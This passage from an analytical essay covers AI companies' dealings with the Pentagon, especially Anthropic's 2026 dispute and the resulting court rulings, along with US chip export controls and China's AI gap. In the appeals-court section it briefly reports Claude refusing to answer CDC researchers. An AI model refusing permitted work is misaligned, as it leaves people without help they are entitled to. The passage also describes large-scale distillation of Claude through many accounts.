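Palantir took over much of Maven in 2019, and the defence start-up Anduril also won work on it. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had received about $50 million of Maven contracts after Google left. Google kept working until its contract ran out, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find replacements, and there is no public sign that it had to wait for them. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that one of the remaining contractors would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

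Google's replacements may have been worse at first, since Google was among the best in the world at computer vision, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would allow a comparison. Any setback was temporary. In 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. Two years later the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

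Google's rivals didn't follow its example. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep selling technology to the American military. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Both companies had a commercial reason to take this position, because they were competing for the cloud contract that Google had just stopped pursuing.

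Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Its competitors had already moved towards military work. OpenAI had removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Anthropic had begun supplying American defence agencies through Palantir that November. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika explained Google's new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. According to *Time*, Hassabis and DeepMind's other leaders had agreed to join Google in 2014 on the condition that their technology would never serve military or surveillance purposes. Almost 200 DeepMind employees asked Google in 2024 to end its military contracts, without success. Five months after dropping the pledge, Google signed its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

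### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic never refused the military as a customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

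The Pentagon knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed the July 2025 contract. That autumn it wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

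Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove that objection. He objected to surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy location records and browsing data from brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. A contract that allows all lawful uses would not prevent surveillance that is already lawful.

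The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and denied that it wanted AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should decide. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If he is right, that was a poor arrangement for a military emergency, and the Pentagon had good reason to object. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

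At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

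Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and repeated his offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

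### The "supply chain risk" label in court

The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. (The administration also calls the Defense Department the Department of War, a name that appears in the court papers.)

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
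| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court cancelled this label and blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its systems and related contracts |

The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after the public announcements. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later conceded that the company did not have the access to do this. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

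The Washington court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court read the second law as covering unreliable suppliers as well as hostile ones. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. According to the California order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Two of the three judges nevertheless thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that Claude might refuse during combat. The third would have required malicious intent under this law too.

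On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on. Until Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

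The label is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. During the California case, government lawyers backed away from his ban on all commercial dealings, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, so a contractor may use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Civilian agencies can buy it too. Anthropic's cyber model, Claude Mythos 5.2, became available to approved American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud on 1 December 2026. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some organisations in an earlier pilot had found at least 129,000 software flaws in four months by their own count, though Anthropic hasn't said how many were serious. Still, the American government evidently wants Anthropic's help with cyber defence, even as its defence department treats the company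 as a risk.

### OpenAI's terms

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. In a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said that its contracts ruled out both uses Anthropic had refused (mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons) as well as "high-stakes automated decisions".

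The contract language that OpenAI published in February helps to explain why the Pentagon accepted its limits after punishing Anthropic for demanding seemingly similar ones. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the ban on independently directing weapons applied only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the rules changed, while OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards and the involvement of its own security-cleared staff.

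Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was not a neutral judge, but the first version of OpenAI's deal drew wide criticism. Some users uninstalled ChatGPT, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

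Anthropic's refusal probably contributed partly to that change. Without the public dispute, few people would have read OpenAI's contract closely enough to complain about it. The Pentagon eventually put in writing a weaker form of one limit that Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but their employers kept or sought Pentagon work.

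### How long the Pentagon waited

The Pentagon announced a replacement for Claude within hours and lined up eight suppliers for classified work in nine weeks, but it took far longer to stop using Claude. It missed its six-month deadline in late August. In September Michael said the transition was about 90% complete, and on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

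Accounts of the transition contradict each other. Michael said that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven and was still in use in the last days before the announcement, including for operations against Iran. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, and several were anonymous. Michael had an interest in making the switch sound easy. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, thought the long delay showed that such systems aren't "plug and play".

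The Pentagon kept using Claude during those seven months, and Anthropic was under orders to keep supplying it. The refusal therefore left the Pentagon with the work of switching, but not with a gap in capability.

It is less clear whether the new models are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. That difference has more to do with the systems than the models, since the official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Both remarks are anecdotal, and no public controlled test exists. A large and lasting loss in quality seems unlikely, except perhaps in cyber work, because the leading models perform similarly on general benchmarks.

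### Armies that need no permission

Developers that publish their models' parameters give up most of their power to refuse military use. Meta's licence for Llama, its open-weight family of models, prohibited such use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's leading research institute, had used an early version with 13 billion parameters to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence and operational decisions. They claimed it performed about 90% as well as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this.

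Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it, because the researchers already had the files and could run them on their own computers. The ban in effect restrained only people who respected the licence. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, arguing that American open models should serve American security. Meta may have planned the change before the report.

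DeepSeek's models later gave the Chinese military a domestic alternative. The licence for V3, released in December 2024, prohibited military use, but DeepSeek released R1 a month later under a standard open-source licence with no such ban. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours.

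Tenders and research papers show what an army wants and what its suppliers claim to offer, which may be far more advanced than what soldiers can use. Reuters could not confirm that all the products existed. ChatBIT was a small model with modest extra training, and nobody has shown that it entered service.

This kind of customer has to wait until a good enough open model appears. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag gives some idea of the delay in general capability. Adapting a model for military use takes more time, and American chip controls may limit how many copies an army can run. An American company doesn't change any of this by refusing to work with the Pentagon. Its refusal helps China's military only if it leaves American forces with a worse model.

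### Whether a developer should refuse

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. A colleague offers George, an unemployed chemist, a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only the consequences count, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this left out George's integrity, because George is specially responsible for what he himself does. A developer could refuse military work for the same reason, even if another developer would immediately take over all of it. That would be a good reason to refuse, though it wouldn't change how anyone else used AI.

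Developers also have practical reasons to refuse. A developer knows better than its customer how its model fails, and a public refusal can alert legislators to a danger when a private warning would not. The customer may also find it hard to switch suppliers, which gives the developer some bargaining power. Anthropic's refusal forced a seven-month migration and probably led to a clearer surveillance clause in a competitor's contract. Google's refusal in 2018 had less effect on its customer, but it kept one of the world's best AI companies out of weapons work for years.

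There is also a strong case for supplying the military. In a democracy, elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide how to fight a war. Troops and civilians may also be safer with a reliable model than with whatever replaces it. And a supplier can ask for limits on how its model is used, which an outsider cannot. Anthropic had both of its limits in force for more than a year while it supplied the Pentagon, but it no longer has a Pentagon contract that could include them.

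But that influence depended on Anthropic's willingness to lose the contract. A supplier that agrees to every new demand to stay involved soon has no limits left. The evidence from these cases favours supplying under firm terms and leaving if the customer insists on removing them, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

The government's response may discourage similar refusals by others. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a supply chain label. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its revenue still more than tripled between February and May, so a company with strong sales elsewhere could survive the punishment, though a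 start-up that depended on defence contracts might not have.

Refusals are also less likely to hold when there are more suppliers. If the Pentagon needs only one willing developer, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, then four developers all refuse 66% of the time, and eight all refuse 43% of the time. But companies watch one another, so a first refusal could make a second more likely, as in an assurance game. Hegseth's remark that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns shows how much his position depended on their silence. OpenAI could have strengthened Anthropic's bargaining position by waiting a few weeks before it signed.

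## US export controls and China's AI developers

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to lengthen its lead in AI by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is the strongest attempt so far by one competitor to slow another. When Google and Anthropic withheld their products from the Pentagon, it bought from other companies, but Chinese developers have no equally good alternative to American chips.

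The Commerce Department justified the controls mainly on military grounds, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has added a safety argument. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy, that if the United States and China were level, neither could risk being careful. He said the United States might spend six months of a two-year lead making its own systems safe, but admitted that the plan might be futile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise takes more care the further ahead it is.

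### Why the controls target computing power

Developers get better models largely by using more computing power. Ideas spread through papers and people who change jobs, but chips are physical goods that come from a handful of factories. The designers of the export controls therefore saw computing power as the ingredient the United States could control, as a speaker recalls in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion.

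Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory, and the United States blocked its sale to China in December 2024. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, had enough Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The article estimates American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's.

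Amodei thinks chipmaking machines matter most for export controls, because a country that owns them can keep making chips. A company that owns enough chips can keep training new models, but a government can immediately cut off access to rented chips.

### How the rules changed

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, responded with the H800, a chip for China with slower connections. Developers learned to train models despite the slower connections, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed test. It added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area to keep buyers from combining many small chips instead. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new rules also covered the foreign subsidiaries of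 Chinese companies.

Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip that is good at running trained models but poor at training new ones. The Trump administration banned these sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. It also dropped, without ever enforcing, the "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had published in January 2025.

The biggest loosening came in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20 (Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, hoped that selling an older American chip would take customers from Huawei. He soon suspected that Beijing had worked out the plan (Eastland, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*, 2025). A formal rule in January 2026 required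 the chips to be tested in the United States and limited shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers. The government also charged a 25% tariff.

Most of the chips never reached their buyers because Beijing held them up. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, so known deliveries total tens of thousands.

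Nvidia's figures don't show how many chips it shipped. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why. CNA's report implies that a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. Even at half the price it would buy 128,000, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile must have come from other sales, or Nvidia hadn't yet counted it as sold.

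On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against another route, renting chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H200s. Suppliers also need licences to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

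Officials say such renting has been illegal since 2023. But the department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the matter may end up in court.

### How Chinese developers found computing power

Chinese developers adapted to the shortage partly by reducing the hardware their models need. One method, quantisation, stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes up less memory. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run on four-bit numbers. American companies use the technique too, but Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

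Chinese chips have helped more with running models than with training them. A manager at a Chinese cloud company told Reuters in December 2025 that the training of leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia. To reduce this reliance, Beijing has barred government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips. It was also considering up to $70 billion in support for domestic chipmakers, according to Bloomberg. Even so, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

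Some of those American chips are legal substitutes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits, with a list price of over $35 billion. Others are smuggled, in one case by a network that replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

Renting computing power abroad has been the main way Chinese developers get access to chips restricted by US export controls. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, though most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

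The most advanced Chinese models may also depend on banned hardware. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, on banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire said in a CFR discussion. Researchers have found numerical patterns in several Chinese open-weight models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). This evidence is indirect and can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them.

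Some gaps in the export controls can be closed. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Open-weight releases help Chinese companies share the cost of catching up. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes how DeepSeek publishes a strong base model, to which other companies can add their own later stages of training. Free models also attract users around the world. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now have Chinese base models, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. But companies find it hard to make money from models anyone can download. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and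 Anthropic do, which limits how many chips they could buy even in an open market.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Six months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek said it had spent only about $6 million on training.

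That figure covered the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out earlier research and experiments. Amodei acknowledged that DeepSeek had made important innovations, but thought the cost was roughly what one should expect. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year.

DeepSeek also had many American chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the total at about 50,000, although DeepSeek never confirmed this. About 10,000 were H100s, which the United States had banned, so DeepSeek must have got them through smugglers or a foreign intermediary. It could have bought its H800s legally before the October 2023 rule, and its H20s were still legal. Amodei argued that the controls were meant to stop a company from getting a million chips, and were never going to stop it from getting tens of thousands.

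At a closed meeting in January 2025, Chinese AI researchers and investors concluded that computing power still mattered after DeepSeek and that demand for it would remain strong. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated their discussion.

DeepSeek's later models support the view that export controls are slowing China's AI developers. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and V3.1, released seven months later, scored slightly less. V3.2 reached 144.6 in December 2025, but OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, and Google's best model was at 154 by December. A chip shortage would explain this lag, but a small company's choices about what to work on would too.

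DeepSeek's rivals also accused it of copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing products. A committee of the House of Representatives judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to make V3 and R1, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The institute, which campaigns for tougher measures, notes that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is some evidence of distillation, but V3 could also have picked up the habit from the many ordinary web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers.

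Anthropic later reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of them, so DeepSeek had at most a modest share. Anthropic has since attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba.

### Fast-following

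ChinaTalk published an analysis in late 2026 of how much China gains from following American developers closely. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. Besides distilling the leader's models, a follower can use training methods that others have already paid to test, and buy specialised training data for much less a few months after the leader did. It can also learn from blog posts and gossip, or steal secrets.

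One analysis estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of American ones. The analysis draws on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It also uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should amount to a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about six and a half months.

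A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation is therefore worth two doublings, the same as giving Chinese developers four times as many chips.

The result is only as reliable as those two estimates. There is little public evidence on how much distillation helps, and the institute relied partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1. If Chinese developers also use their chips more efficiently than American ones, some of what looks like copying is their own innovation. The ChinaTalk article questions this, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments, and discoveries spread in both directions. It also suggests that American companies hold back their best models for longer, which would make the real lead about two months longer than the headline figures.

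Others are more sceptical about how much distillation helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that it can help a company catch up faster, but that the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described is very mixed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

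New defences against distillation may show how much it helps Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious customers, and Anthropic says early results suggest a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers can collect. If distillation is worth six months of progress and the defences hold, China's gap with the US should widen noticeably in 2027. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences, and customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so the defences may not hold.

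### How large the gap is

Most estimates of China's lag are close to Epoch's average. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a lower estimate because it expects American companies to divide their larger supply of chips among more developers and uses.

| Source | What it covers | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since 2023, by release date | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
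| 80,000 Hours | Results on dozens of AI tests | 6.5 months |
| AI Futures Project | Expected lag in general capability | 3 to 6 months |
| CFR, citing the American and British governments | Cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 | About 6 months |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch's average plus unreleased American models | About 9 months |

The gap looks much smaller in some comparisons of test scores. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times cites a Stanford report that puts the best American models only 2.7% ahead (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). That percentage doesn't measure how long it takes to gain the last few points.

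Epoch estimates how long ago American models were as good as China's are now. For a government considering slowing down, the more useful figure is how long China will take to reach today's American level. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the second figure is a forecast and so less certain. The two gaps are equal only if China keeps advancing at America's earlier pace. Forecasts vary. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expected it in February 2027 (ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*).

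### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and each month of its normal progress counts as one unit. If it slows to a pace of *p* and the follower moves at *f*, the lead shrinks by *f* − *p* units a month and is gone after

7 / (*f* − *p*) months.

If the leader halves its pace and the follower keeps its own, a seven-month lead lasts 7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. But a follower that depends on copying the leader will have less to copy. If that slows it to three quarters of its normal pace, the lead lasts 7 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 28 months.

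| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | 7-month lead lasts | 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 14 months | 18 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 months | 36 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| Stopped | Full | 7 months | 9 months |
| Stopped | Three quarters | 9 months | 12 months |

Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow down, so the three-quarters figure is only an illustration. Their pace probably wouldn't stay constant. They could keep learning from existing American models for a while, then slow down as they caught up and had nothing left to copy.

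ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead less than one might expect. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, American developers who gave up half of theirs would lose about three months. Requiring them to test finished models for another six months before release might hardly change the gap, because Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy each one.

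Here *R*, the follower's reaction, could be positive. If every American developer stopped, AGI would be delayed by the seven-month lead plus whatever time Chinese developers lost by having nobody to follow. The total delay could be about 14 months, or near seven if Chinese developers had already learned most of what they needed. A single American company would cause a much shorter delay by stopping, since its Chinese rivals could follow the others.

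### What Beijing wants

People who oppose an American slowdown usually assume that China is racing for AGI. China's cabinet set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But a country can become the most influential AI power by selling and using the technology widely, without building AGI first.

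The Chinese cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly promotes wide use of AI, with targets of more than 70% of the country using AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as following closely, catching up in chipmaking and winning in applications such as manufacturing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies promoted the idea of a race because they wanted to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that the idea may rest on a misreading of China's priorities.

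Beijing also does not seem to be pursuing AGI as fast as it can. In 2023, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators, concerned mainly about political content, worked out how to approve them. Beijing has also left 600,000 useful chips in Hong Kong, which a government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would be unlikely to do. It does still care about frontier AI. The Information reported in July 2026 that Beijing would let companies buy some H200s for training but wanted them to run their models on Chinese chips.

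Chinese developers can be more ambitious than their government. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI.

Chinese officials and experts reject the American framing. When Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay in September 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked for open, inclusive development. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wanted the others to. Global Times chose experts who agreed with its line, but Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion by asking for tighter chip controls in the same essay. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress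 is the problem.

The evidence fits the view that China's government mainly wants wide use of AI and independence from American suppliers, while some Chinese companies want AGI. This distinction may matter less for the race than it seems, because a country seven months behind the leader could reach AGI soon after it, even if its government never set out to race.

### Whether the controls buy time

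The controls hold Chinese developers back. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", and buyers are so short of chips that they pay high prices on the unofficial market. The controls also help American developers, who are short of chips themselves and buy those that China can't. This widens the American lead further, but it also speeds up progress at the frontier.

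It is harder to tell how much of the seven-month gap comes from the controls. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Without them, those companies could have 1.6 times as much computing power on the same budgets. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, that would narrow the gap by a little over two months. The effect may be larger, because Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy freely. But they also spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and China's own import limits have added to the shortage.

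Opponents think the controls make the race more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that worldwide safety rules require China's participation, and that trying to contain China makes them harder to agree on. It warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could lead to "safety catastrophes".

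This is a serious drawback in an assurance game, which depends on trust, because China has little reason to trust a country that is trying to cripple its industry. China has already retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and after the November rule it promised further countermeasures. The two governments still agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, so the damage isn't total. The Cairo Review's claim that leading Chinese developers have little or no connection with the military looks weaker now that the military has requested DeepSeek's models in so many tenders.

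Critics also say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia says the controls "fueled America's foreign competitors". This is probably true, but Beijing kept pushing for independence even after Washington offered it the H200, so selling China more chips may no longer stop that push. Amodei expects China to catch up in chipmaking in 10 to 15 years, which he thinks is too late to matter if the critical period ends by 2030.

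His argument also requires the United States to use the time it gains to work on safety. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. They kept citing other Chinese advantages, many of which look weak on inspection. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If Washington always wants a longer lead before it slows down, it won't use the time the controls provide.

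## The proposal for a national AGI project, and the atomic bomb precedent

Some Americans want to make their country's lead over China so large that the race ends. They propose that the government bring the best researchers and most of the chips into one national project and build AGI before anyone else can. Their model is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. The race to build the bomb is a good test of their plan, because historians now know what each side was doing and how badly its leaders misjudged the other side.

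### The case for winning outright

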